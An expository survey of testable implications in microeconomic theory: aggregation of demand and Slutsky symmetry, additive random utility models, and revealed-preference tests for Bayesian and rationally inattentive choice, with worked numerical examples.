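### Why average demand is a poor guide

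Economists have often applied the Slutsky conditions to average demand, as if a single consumer had chosen it. As *Untestability of Average Slutsky Symmetry* recounts, Arthur Lewbel showed in 2001 that average demand can violate these conditions when everyone is rational and satisfy them when people are not.

For the first case, suppose two goods each have a price of 1 and everyone has an income of 10. Half the people always buy five units of good 1 and spend the rest on good 2. The other half need eight units of good 2 and spend what is left on equal amounts of both goods, so they buy (1, 9). The average bundle is (3, 7). Now the price of good 1 rises to 2, and everyone's income rises to 13, which is just enough to buy the original average bundle. The first group buys (5, 3) and the second about (1.67, 9.67), so the new average is about (3.33, 6.33).

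A consumer who bought these two average bundles would violate GARP, even though everyone has a stable preference. The new bundle would have cost 9.67 at the old prices, less than the 10 spent, and the old bundle was still affordable at the new prices. The violation arises because an extra income of 3 is too little to compensate the first group, who buy five units, and too much for the second group, who buy one. The second group spends part of its gain on good 1, while the first group doesn't buy less of it.

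Becker's consumers, who pick a random point on their budget line, are an example of the second case. On average they buy the midpoint of the line, like someone who always spends half their income on each good. Their average demand therefore fits a preference perfectly, although some of their individual purchases contradict each other.

In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that rational consumers with sufficiently different preferences can produce almost any pattern of total demand in a market. Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1990 that "in the aggregate, the hypothesis of rational behaviour has, in general, no implications". Maes and Malhotra (2024) argue in *Beyond the Mean* that this pessimism comes mainly from looking only at averages.

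### Two goods

With two goods, the economist can use the quantiles of demand for good 1. The τ quantile Q(τ) is the amount that a share τ of the population does not exceed, so Q(0.5) is the median. Hausman and Newey (2016), in *Individual Heterogeneity and Average Welfare*, prove that a rational population can produce the observed distributions if and only if every quantile satisfies the Slutsky inequality at every price p and income m:

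∂Q/∂p + Q·∂Q/∂m ≤ 0.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the price rises slightly. Only people buying close to the quantile amount Q affect how the quantile moves, so it moves by the average change in purchases among the people who buy exactly Q. The same holds when income rises. Because these people all buy the same amount, averaging their individual Slutsky inequalities gives the inequality for the quantile. Hausman and Newey credit this argument to Holger Dette, Stefan Hoderlein and Natalie Neumeyer.

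To show sufficiency, we can construct a population with one person for each τ, who always buys Q(τ). Their purchases have the observed distribution at every budget. Each person's demand satisfies the Slutsky inequality, and symmetry holds automatically with two goods, so each person maximizes utility.

These imaginary people may have little in common with the actual ones. Suppose everyone chooses uniformly at random from their budget line, as Becker's consumers do. The 0.25 quantile of demand for good 1 is then always a quarter of the most that anyone could buy, which is the amount bought by someone who always spends a quarter of their income on good 1. The same reasoning applies to every other quantile. At every price and income, the population's purchases therefore have the same distribution as those of people who each spend a fixed share of their income on good 1, with the shares spread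 evenly between 0 and 1, so the population passes the test.

Even if everyone is rational, the distributions don't determine how much a price rise hurts people on average. Hausman and Newey's *Supplement to "Individual Heterogeneity and Average Welfare"* (2016) proves this with an example. At price p and income m, each person buys a − p + bm units of a good, where a is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and b is 1/3 for half the people and 2/3 for the other half. Everyone has an income of 0.75, and the price rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The average loss, measured as the fall in income that would be equally bad, is 0.070673. An imaginary population built from the quantiles of demand has the same distributions, but its average loss is 0.070774.

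The gap is small here, and the economist can limit it in general by assuming bounds on income effects. If an extra unit of income raises each person's purchases by between 1/3 and 2/3, Hausman and Newey's method puts the average loss in this example between 0.0702 and 0.0713. The calculation needs only average demand and the two bounds.

### Testing with the mean and the variance

Maes and Malhotra derive conditions that an economist can check without knowing the whole distribution. Each rational person's demand x for good 1 satisfies ∂x/∂p + x·∂x/∂m ≤ 0. The second term is half the derivative of x² with respect to income. Averaging over the population therefore gives

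∂M₁/∂p + ½·∂M₂/∂m ≤ 0,

where M₁ is the average of x and M₂ is the average of x². Since M₂ equals the variance plus the square of the mean, the economist needs only the mean and variance of demand at each budget.

The example with two groups satisfies this condition, although its average demand failed the test. At the original prices, average demand falls with price at a rate of 1/4 and rises with income at the same rate. Treating the average as one consumer's demand gives −1/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 1/2, which violates the Slutsky inequality. But M₂ rises with income at a rate of 1/2, so the correct expression is −1/4 + 1/4 = 0. It is zero because neither group substitutes between the goods when compensated.

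The substitution effect computed from average demand differs from the average of people's own substitution effects by half the rate at which the variance of demand changes with income. Maes and Malhotra show that, even if average demand fits a preference, the two match only if this variance doesn't change with income. With more goods, the covariances must not change with income either. Otherwise the preference fitted to average demand can mislead about the population's welfare.

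Multiplying each person's inequality by x, x² and so on before averaging gives further conditions, which involve higher moments such as the average of x³. Each condition is a weighted average of the quantile conditions. The unmultiplied average weights all quantiles equally, so other quantiles can offset a violation at one of them. Multiplying by powers of x gives more weight to people who buy a lot. The weights can be any polynomial in x that is never negative over the range of observed purchases. Together, the conditions from all such polynomials are equivalent to the existence of a rational population, because polynomials can approximate weights concentrated around any single quantile.

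Maes and Malhotra calculated how well a test using the first three moments detects irrationality in a population where people differ in how they respond to price and income. The share of irrational people ranged from under 30% to over 70%, depending on the budget. The test rejected rationality at budgets where more than about 40% to 50% were irrational, much like a test at three quantiles. These figures use the exact moments, so they leave out sampling error. Random recording errors do less harm. If they are independent of demand and have the same distribution at every budget, they add a constant to M₂ that differentiation removes.

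### Three or more goods

With more goods, the average Slutsky matrix has off-diagonal entries. Writing E for the average over the population, the entry for goods i and j is

s̄ᵢⱼ = ∂E[xᵢ]/∂pⱼ + E[xⱼ·∂xᵢ/∂m].

The economist can calculate the first term from average demand. The second depends on whether people who buy a lot of good j also have purchases of good i that respond strongly to income. To find out, the economist would have to observe the same people at two incomes.

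Adding the entry for j and i solves part of the problem, because xⱼ·∂xᵢ/∂m + xᵢ·∂xⱼ/∂m is the derivative of the product xᵢxⱼ. The economist sees both purchases of each person at a given budget, so the average product is known. Hence

s̄ᵢⱼ + s̄ⱼᵢ = ∂E[xᵢ]/∂pⱼ + ∂E[xⱼ]/∂pᵢ + ∂E[xᵢxⱼ]/∂m.

The data therefore determine s̄ᵢⱼ + s̄ⱼᵢ. That is enough to test negative semidefiniteness, because both entries are multiplied by vᵢvⱼ in the double sum Σᵢ Σⱼ s̄ᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ. If the double sum is positive for some list of price changes v, some people must be irrational.

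Dette, Hoderlein and Neumeyer established this in 2016 and developed a statistical test. Their condition is stronger than the one for the average, because it applies at every quantile. For given price changes v, the economist calculates v·x for each person, which is how much more the person's current bundle would cost. If Q is a quantile of v·x, the argument for two goods gives

Σⱼ vⱼ·∂Q/∂pⱼ + Q·∂Q/∂m ≤ 0.

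### Why a symmetric average always fits

Rationality also requires symmetry, but the data don't determine s̄ᵢⱼ and s̄ⱼᵢ separately. An example with three goods illustrates the problem. Suppose each person always spends fixed shares of income on goods 1 and 2 and the rest on the numeraire. If the two shares are plotted against each other, people are spread evenly around a circle with centre (1/3, 1/3) and radius 0.2. This is Cobb-Douglas demand, so everyone is rational. With an income of 100 and all prices at 1, s̄₁₂ and s̄₂₁ are both 11.1.

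In a second population, people are spread around the same circle, but each person moves anticlockwise as their income rises, by about 0.6 degrees for every 1%. The circle as a whole looks the same at every income, so the two populations have identical distributions of demand at all prices and incomes. But in the second population s̄₁₂ is 9.1 and s̄₂₁ is 13.1, which still sum to 22.2. Nobody has a stable preference, because everyone's Slutsky matrix is asymmetric at almost every income. If people moved around the circle faster, the gap between the two entries would be larger, so the data are compatible with any value of s̄₁₂.

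In *Untestability of Average Slutsky Symmetry*, Haruki Kono proves that average Slutsky symmetry cannot be tested when there are at least three goods and the distributions vary smoothly with prices and income. The data fix the sum of entries (i, j) and (j, i) of the average Slutsky matrix, and the identified set contains every continuous matrix with these sums. Splitting each sum equally gives a symmetric matrix, so some population with a symmetric average matrix fits any such data.

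The proof first constructs a population with the observed distributions, in which each person's demand changes smoothly with prices and income. It then adds movements like the rotation around the circle, which change how each person responds to income but leave the distribution at every budget unchanged. By choosing the right movements, Kono can give the average matrix any entries with the required sums.

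Maes and Malhotra showed that if everyone is assumed to satisfy symmetry, the mean and covariances of demand determine the average Slutsky matrix exactly. These give the sum of each entry and its mirror entry across the diagonal, and symmetry makes the two equal, so each is half the sum. An economist who uses this matrix to predict the effect of a tax is therefore assuming symmetry, which the average matrix can't be used to test.

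### Ways to test symmetry

One remedy is to observe each person at two different budgets. If the economist knows the joint distribution of people's demands at every pair of budgets, they can calculate the average of xⱼ·∂xᵢ/∂m, and therefore the average Slutsky matrix. In the example, observing the same people at incomes of 100 and 101 would show whether they move around the circle.

Kono's other remedy is to assume limits on income elasticities. A good's income elasticity is the percentage by which a person's purchases rise when income rises by 1%. If all elasticities lie between ℓ and u, the difference s̄ᵢⱼ − s̄ⱼᵢ lies within

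(u − ℓ)·E[xᵢxⱼ]/m

of ∂E[xᵢ]/∂pⱼ − ∂E[xⱼ]/∂pᵢ. Symmetry fails if this range doesn't include zero. Suppose that income is 100, the average product of purchases of the two goods is 1,000, and elasticities are between 0.8 and 1.2. The margin is then 0.4 × 1,000/100 = 4. If average demand for good 1 rises with the price of good 2 at a rate of 7, and average demand for good 2 rises with the price of good 1 at a rate of 2, the difference of 5 exceeds the margin, so some people violate symmetry. With elasticities between 0.5 and 1.5 the margin would be 10, and the same data would fit. Kono does not develop a statistical test that allows for sampling error.

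A test might also look beyond the average. Suppose s₁₂ exceeds s₂₁ by 2 for half the people and falls short by 2 for the other half. The average matrix is then symmetric, although no individual's matrix is. If the two halves tend to buy different bundles, a condition applied separately to the buyers of each bundle might detect the asymmetry. Kono's theorem concerns only the average, so it doesn't rule out such a condition.

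Gunsilius and Sithole (2026), in *Nonparametric Testability of Slutsky Symmetry*, say they have found a testable condition implied by Slutsky symmetry, which would refute a conjecture they attribute to Maes and Malhotra that symmetry is untestable in this setting. The condition is an equation for each pair of goods and each pair of quantities. One side uses the quantiles of demand for one good among people who buy a given amount of the other, and the other side reverses the roles of the goods. Both sides include corrections for changes in who buys the given amount when prices or income change.

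As printed, however, the equation can't be violated. Take the median amount of good 1 among people who buy three units of good 2. If a price change raises this median, the share of these people who buy no more than the old median must fall by a corresponding amount. Each side of the equation adds the change in the median to the change in this share divided by the density of demand at the median, and the two always cancel. The correction terms for income and for the amount of good 2 cancel in the same way, so both sides are zero for every demand distribution, whether or not people are rational. The equation therefore doesn't settle whether symmetry is testable in a cross-section.

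Any valid condition would also miss some irrational populations. The people who move around the circle have the same distributions of demand as a rational population, so no test based on those distributions could tell the two apart.

### Choosing one product out of several

Many decisions are about which product to buy rather than how much, such as whether to take the bus, take a taxi or walk. Here the economist knows the share Pⱼ of people who choose each alternative j at all prices and incomes. Let aⱼ be the money a person has left after paying for j. In Daniel McFadden's *additive random utility model*, the utility of alternative j is hⱼ(aⱼ) + εⱼ, where hⱼ is an increasing function that is the same for everyone and εⱼ is the person's taste for j.

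Huw Williams, Andrew Daly and Stan Zachary worked out the conditions for the case without income effects in the late 1970s. In that case utility rises one for one with the money left, so hⱼ(aⱼ) = aⱼ. The central condition is symmetry:

∂Pⱼ/∂aₖ = ∂Pₖ/∂aⱼ for any two alternatives j and k.

If a small cut in the taxi fare moves 2% of travellers from the bus to the taxi, then an equal cut in the bus fare moves 2% from the taxi to the bus. The travellers who switch are almost indifferent between the two and prefer both to walking. Either cut changes the difference in utility between taxi and bus by the same amount, so it moves equally many of them.

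With income effects, this symmetry fails even if everyone is rational. Suppose hⱼ(aⱼ) = √aⱼ and everyone has an income of 20. The bus costs 4, which leaves 16, and the taxi costs 11, which leaves 9. An extra unit of money adds about 1/8 to the utility of taking the bus but 1/6 to that of taking the taxi. A small cut in the taxi fare therefore moves 4/3 times as many people from the bus to the taxi as an equal cut in the bus fare moves from the taxi to the bus.

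Bhattacharya (2025), in *Integrability and identification in multinomial choice models*, shows what replaces symmetry. If the choice probabilities are smooth enough, they come from an additive random utility model if and only if three conditions hold:

- Pⱼ rises with aⱼ and falls with the money left under any other alternative.
- The ratio of ∂Pⱼ/∂aₖ to ∂Pₖ/∂aⱼ equals Gₖ(aₖ)/Gⱼ(aⱼ) for some positive functions G, one for each alternative. It therefore doesn't depend on the prices of the remaining alternatives.
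- Differentiating Pⱼ once with respect to the money left under each of the other alternatives gives a number that is never negative if there is an even number of others, and never positive if there is an odd number.

The second condition holds because the ratio equals h′ₖ(aₖ)/h′ⱼ(aⱼ), the relative value of extra money under the two alternatives. In the example, this is 3/4 or 4/3, depending on the order of the alternatives. The third condition ensures that the density of people who are indifferent among all the alternatives is never negative, so it is the counterpart of the Block-Marschak conditions.

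The proof also recovers the preferences. The functions G are proportional to the marginal utilities of money, so integrating them gives each hⱼ, and the choice probabilities then determine the distribution of tastes. As a corollary, Daly and Zachary's symmetry condition holds exactly when choice probabilities don't depend on income. Economists therefore impose a false condition if they use it on data in which richer people take more taxis.

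The conditions are formulas, so an economist can build them into an estimate of the choice probabilities, whereas Kitamura and Stoye's method requires a search over types that depends on which budgets are in the data. Bhattacharya also uses them to bound the choice probabilities at prices nobody has faced, such as those after a new tax. But the additive model restricts how people's preferences can differ, while Kitamura and Stoye's method allows any differences. Suppose Anna and Ben have the same income and face the same fares, and Anna takes the bus while Ben takes a taxi. The additive model then implies that they would never swap choices, whatever the fares, as long as their incomes stayed equal. An economist who sees each person choose only once can't check this.

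## What can be tested when people learn about the state of the world before choosing?

In random utility models, choices vary because preferences vary. But someone with a fixed preference may also choose differently from day to day because what they know changes. A person deciding whether to take an umbrella may have checked the forecast, looked at the sky or done neither, and an economist who observes only the choice can't tell which.

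In these models, the payoff from an action depends on a *state of the world*, such as whether it rains. The person starts with a *prior*, which gives each state a probability, then receives some information and uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a *posterior*. The person takes the action with the highest expected payoff given the posterior. The economist knows the payoffs but not the information. Observation is complete if the economist knows how often the person takes each action in every state. It is partial if the economist knows only how often the person takes each action overall or, for a series of decisions, only the actions on the path the person followed.

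### Switching from one action to another

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. The payoff is 1 if the person takes an umbrella on a rainy day or leaves it at home on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. The economist finds that the person took the umbrella on half of the rainy days and half of the dry days. Taking it was therefore right on 15% of all days and wrong on 35%. If the person had left it at home on the days they took it, they would have raised their average daily payoff by 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2.

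No information can explain this behaviour. Whatever the person knew on a given morning, taking the umbrella made sense only if the chance of rain was at least 50%. It should therefore have rained on at least half of the days they took it, but it rained on only 30%.

In general, let μ(ω) be the probability of state ω, P(a|ω) the frequency with which the person takes action a in that state, and u(a, ω) the payoff. For every action a that the person takes and every alternative b, the *switching condition* requires

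Σ μ(ω)P(a|ω)u(a, ω) ≥ Σ μ(ω)P(a|ω)u(b, ω), summed over all states ω.

Caplin and Martin (2015) proved in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* that a person's choices are consistent with those of a Bayesian who maximizes expected utility if and only if the person could not raise utility by switching wholesale from one action to another.

The condition is necessary because a is at least as good as b at every posterior at which the person takes a, and therefore also on average. To prove that it is sufficient, suppose the person's only information is a recommendation to take a particular action. After a recommendation to take a, the probability of state ω is μ(ω)P(a|ω) divided by the overall frequency of a. Economists call these probabilities the *revealed posterior*. Under the switching condition, a is a best action at this posterior, so following the recommendations is optimal and reproduces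 the observed frequencies. The person's actual information may have been more detailed than these recommendations.

In the umbrella example, the condition requires only that the share of dry days on which the person takes the umbrella be at most 3/7 of the share of rainy days on which they do. Someone who takes it on half of the rainy days can take it on at most about 21% of the dry ones.

The condition allows for mistakes that look like changes of preference. In a 2011 draft, Caplin and Martin consider a person who chooses between two prizes, A and B, that appear in either order with equal probability. The person takes A 90% of the time when it is in the first position but only 30% of the time when it is in the second. A is therefore the prize they get in 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7) = 56% of the cases where they pick the first position and 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75% of the cases where they pick the second.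 Since whichever position they pick is more likely to contain A, these choices fit someone who always prefers A but often can't tell which prize is which.

Limited information can also produce choice frequencies that no random utility model fits. Suppose a shopper values a good wine at 10, a decent one at 6 and a bad one at 0, and can't tell the good bottle from the bad one. If the shop has only the good and the decent wine, the shopper takes the good one. If it also has the bad one, picking one of the two bottles that look alike is worth 5 on average, so the shopper takes the decent wine. Adding the bad wine raises the decent wine's share from 0 to 100%, which violates regularity.

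### When attention is costly

People may pay more attention when more is at stake. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, developed a test for a general model in which a person chooses information to maximize the expected payoff minus the cost of that information. The economist doesn't know the costs of different kinds of information but assumes they are the same in every decision problem.

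To test the model, the economist needs state-by-state choices from several problems with the same states. In a typical experiment, subjects judge an image, and the reward for a correct answer varies between rounds. Suppose there are two equally likely answers, and a subject is right 80% of the time for a reward of 10 but only 70% of the time for a reward of 20. Each round satisfies the switching condition, because the subject does better than chance whichever answer they give. Their average payoffs add up to 8 + 14 = 22. If they had swapped their attention between the two rounds, they would have earned 7 + 16 = 23 at the same total cost of attention, so they did not choose their attention optimally.

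The same reasoning applies to any number of problems. Let G(A, π) be the highest expected payoff in problem A with information π, and K(π) the cost of π. If the person chose πⱼ in problem Aⱼ, then

G(Aⱼ, πⱼ) − K(πⱼ) ≥ G(Aⱼ, πⱼ₊₁) − K(πⱼ₊₁).

Adding these inequalities around a cycle of problems cancels the costs, so the total payoff with the chosen information must be at least as high as the total when each problem receives the next one's information instead. The economist can't see πⱼ but can replace it with the recommendations described above. These give the same payoff as πⱼ in the problem where the person used it and never a higher payoff in any other problem, so the inequality still holds.

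Checking pairs of problems is not enough. Suppose a contestant faces three yes/no questions on each of three days. Both answers to each question are equally likely, and the contestant has time to look up only one answer a day.

| Day | Reward for question 1 | Reward for question 2 | Reward for question 3 | Question looked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

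Looking up a question is worth half its reward, because a guess is right half the time. The contestant gains 2 each day, or 6 in total. Swapping the questions looked up on any two days would reduce the joint gain on those days from 4 to 3. But if the contestant had looked up question 2 on the first day, question 3 on the second and question 1 on the third, the total gain would have been 9. No lookup costs can explain the choices, because question 2 would have to cost more than question 1, question 3 more than question 2, and question 1 more than question 3.

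Caplin and Dean prove that the switching condition and this cycle condition are together sufficient. If no cycle raises the total payoff, no reassignment of information among the problems does. By a 1957 result of Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann, each kind of information then has a price at which every problem's own information is the best one to buy. These prices serve as the costs. They satisfy

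Kₗ − Kⱼ ≥ G(Aⱼ, πₗ) − G(Aⱼ, πⱼ) for all problems j and l.

Like the Afriat inequalities, this system has a solution exactly when the data contain no forbidden cycle. But it has no counterpart to the marginal utilities of money λₜ, because payoffs and costs are in the same units. In Afriat's theorem, suitable λ's can offset a negative total around a loop whose terms have mixed signs. Without them, any loop with a negative total rules out a solution, so the economist must know how large the payoffs are as well as how the person ranks them.

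Assuming concave utility adds no testable restriction in Afriat's theorem, and Caplin and Dean show a similar result for information costs. Any data that fit the model also fit a version in which better information never costs less, having no information has zero cost, and choosing at random between two kinds of information costs no more than their average cost.

Consistent choices also put bounds on the costs. If the subject had been right 70% of the time for a reward of 10 and 80% of the time for a reward of 20, the extra accuracy would have been worth 1 in the first round and 2 in the second. Since the subject acquired it only in the second, it would have cost at least 1 and at most 2. A fixed limit on attention with no costs could not explain these choices, because the subject could then have been right 80% of the time in both rounds.

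### When someone else supplies the information

A person's information may come from a *sender* who wants to influence them, such as a company that decides which tests of its product to publish. Mensch (2026) asks in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* whether state-by-state choices could result from a sender choosing the information that best serves an unknown purpose. If the sender could be indifferent between all actions, any choices that pass the switching condition would be consistent with this, so Mensch assumes that the sender provides information only if doing so is strictly better than providing none.

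Mensch's example has two equally likely states. The receiver's revealed posterior for state 2 is 0.4 three-quarters of the time and 0.8 otherwise. At 0.4, they take an action that is optimal for all beliefs between 0.2 and 0.6. The sender could have replaced the belief of 0.4 with 0.2 one-third of the time and 0.5 two-thirds of the time. This would have changed neither how often the receiver takes each action in each state nor the sender's payoff.

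But a receiver with a belief of 0.5 has learned nothing. If information helps the sender, this belief must give the sender a below-average payoff, and the beliefs 0.2 and 0.8 must together give an above-average one. Those two beliefs would now be equally common and average 0.5, so the sender could have used them alone and done better. The original information was therefore not optimal for any sender who gains from persuasion. Mensch proves that the switching condition, together with a condition that excludes all such rearrangements across the observed menus, is necessary and sufficient.

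### When only overall frequencies are known

State-by-state data are often unavailable. For example, an economist may know how often a judge grants bail, but not how often the judge grants it to defendants who would go on to reoffend. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2024) characterizes the overall choice frequencies that are consistent with a given prior and given payoffs.

Suppose the person takes the umbrella on a share f of all days. On those days their posterior for rain is at least 0.5, and on the others it is at least 0. A Bayesian's posteriors average to the prior, which is 0.3, so 0.5f is at most 0.3 and f is at most 60%. A person can reach this limit by taking the umbrella on every rainy day and on 3/7 of the dry ones. f can be as low as 0, because someone without any information would always leave the umbrella at home.

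The economist can therefore refute the theory only if the person takes the umbrella on more than 60% of days. Someone who takes it on half of the rainy days and half of the dry days passes the test, because a well-informed person could also take it on 50% of days.

With two states, the general test has the same form. For each action, the economist finds the lowest and highest probability of state 2 at which the action is optimal. The prior probability of state 2 must lie between the average of the lower limits and the average of the upper limits, both weighted by how often the person takes each action. If the economist doesn't know the prior, the values in this range form its identified set. For example, someone who takes the umbrella half the time must have a prior probability of rain between 0.25 and 0.75.

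The frequencies also restrict preferences. If the chance of rain is 30% and the person takes the umbrella on 90% of days, they must mind getting wet at least twice as much as carrying it for nothing. But Doval and colleagues point out that nothing is testable if the economist knows neither the prior nor the payoffs, because the person could be indifferent between all the actions they take.

Further restrictions appear with more states. Suppose there are three, matching the state pays 1, and the person takes each action one-third of the time. They take action 1 only if state 1 has a probability of at least 1/3 after learning, so its prior probability must be at least 1/9, and the same applies to the other states. The prior probability of state 1 can also exceed that of state 2 by at most 1/2. This is because the difference after learning is at most 1 when the person takes action 1, 0 when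 they take action 2, and 1/2 when they take action 3, and these limits average to 1/2.

Doval and colleagues prove that limits of these two kinds, on the probability of each state and on the average advantage of one action over another, are sufficient for up to three states. An example based on their payoffs shows that the limits are not always sufficient for four. Compared with doing nothing, launching a product gains 5 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, 5 in the third and 9 in the fourth. The third state has a probability of 70%, and the others have a probability of 10% each. A firm that launches half the time satisfies both kinds of limit, even though no information about the state could justify launching that often.

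But the firm must at least break even on average when it launches. To launch as often as possible, it should launch whenever it would gain 5, which adds 0.5 to its average payoff, and whenever it would lose only 1, which subtracts 0.1. The remaining 0.4 can offset losses of 5 on another 8% of occasions, so the firm can launch at most 28% of the time. For any finite set of states and actions, the exact test is a finite list of inequalities, and Doval and colleagues derive explicit formulas for some classes of payoffs, including all problems with two actions.

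### When only one path is known

An economist may see only the sequence of choices a person made. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) ask which sequences of choices a Bayesian could make if information arrives over time.

In one of their examples, a project requires two rounds of investment of 1 each, and returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing otherwise. A firm invests in the first round and then pulls back, losing 1. Not investing would have been better in both states, but the firm may have received good news before the first round and bad news before the second. It couldn't have used the advice "don't invest if you are going to pull back", because it didn't know before the first round that it would pull back.

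de Oliveira and Lamba therefore consider only *deviation rules* that a person could follow at the time. A deviation rule replaces each planned action with another one, or with a lottery, and may depend on the actions planned so far but not on later ones. They prove that no information can explain a path if and only if some deviation rule increases the payoff from that path in every state and never reduces the payoff from any other path. For a single decision, this is a result of Abraham Wald and David Pearce, that an action is not optimal for any belief exactly when some lottery over actions does better in every state. The economist can search for a deviation rule by linear programming.

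Their other example is a firm that can bet on one of two technologies now or wait. The right choice pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3, but waiting multiplies the payoff by δ < 1. A firm that waits gets at most 5δ, while tossing a coin between the two technologies now pays 4 on average in either state, so waiting is irrational if δ is below 0.8. If δ is at least 0.8, a firm that considers the two equally likely to be right, and expects to learn later which one is, can reasonably wait.

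Risk aversion makes a path harder to refute because it makes the coin toss less attractive. If the payoffs are in money and the firm's utility is the square root of the payoff, waiting can be rational for any δ above about 0.787.

The frequencies of paths across many firms are more informative than a single path. If a share g of firms invest and then pull back, they lose 1 each. The others gain at most 2, so the average payoff is at most −g + 2(1 − g). This must be at least 0, the payoff from never investing, so at most two-thirds of firms can pull back. In the other example, at most a share 3 − 2/δ can wait and then choose a particular technology, which is 78% if δ is 0.9. (In their introduction, de Oliveira and Lamba describe this as the limit on waiting at all, but if δ is at least 0.8, every firm could wait.)

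These limits assume that firms receive independent information. If all firms hear the same good news and then the same bad news, they may all invest and then pull back, and only the test for a single path remains valid.

The test becomes stricter if the economist also knows the state each firm faced. Suppose half the firms pull back and half invest twice. These frequencies alone pass the test, since conditions may have been good for every firm that invested twice. But if conditions were good for only half of those firms, their average payoff was 0 and the average for all firms was −0.5, which is worse than never investing.

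### What Bayesian updating implies on its own

All these tests assume that people have correct beliefs about how their information relates to the state. Caplin and Martin justify this by arguing that someone who has made a decision many times learns what tends to follow from each choice. Molavi (2021) drops the assumption in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*. There, the economist directly observes the beliefs of many people who start with the same prior and receive independent information, but people may have any model of how that information arises.

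Almost nothing can be tested. With finitely many states, the only requirement is that the posterior give no probability to a state the prior ruled out, a condition called *absolute continuity*. Even this can fail if people receive information they had considered impossible, because Bayes' rule then doesn't apply.

In Molavi's example, everyone initially gives a statement a 50% chance of being true. A quarter of the people then raise this to 80%, and the rest become certain that it is true, so the average posterior is 95%. If people had correct beliefs about their information, the average would have to be 50%, since nobody can expect their confidence to rise. But the changes fit Bayes' rule if people had given a 43.75% probability to receiving other news that would have proved the statement false. This news never arrived, so people updated correctly but from a mistaken model.

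The person who takes an umbrella on half of the rainy days and half of the dry ones could be a Bayesian of this kind, who follows a useless forecast because they believe it is always right. To refute Bayesian updating, economists need to know something about people's models. In the laboratory, an experimenter can tell subjects exactly how the information arises and then check whether their posteriors average out to the prior. If economists can instead ask people how likely they think each piece of news is in each state, the answers determine which posteriors Bayes' rule allows.
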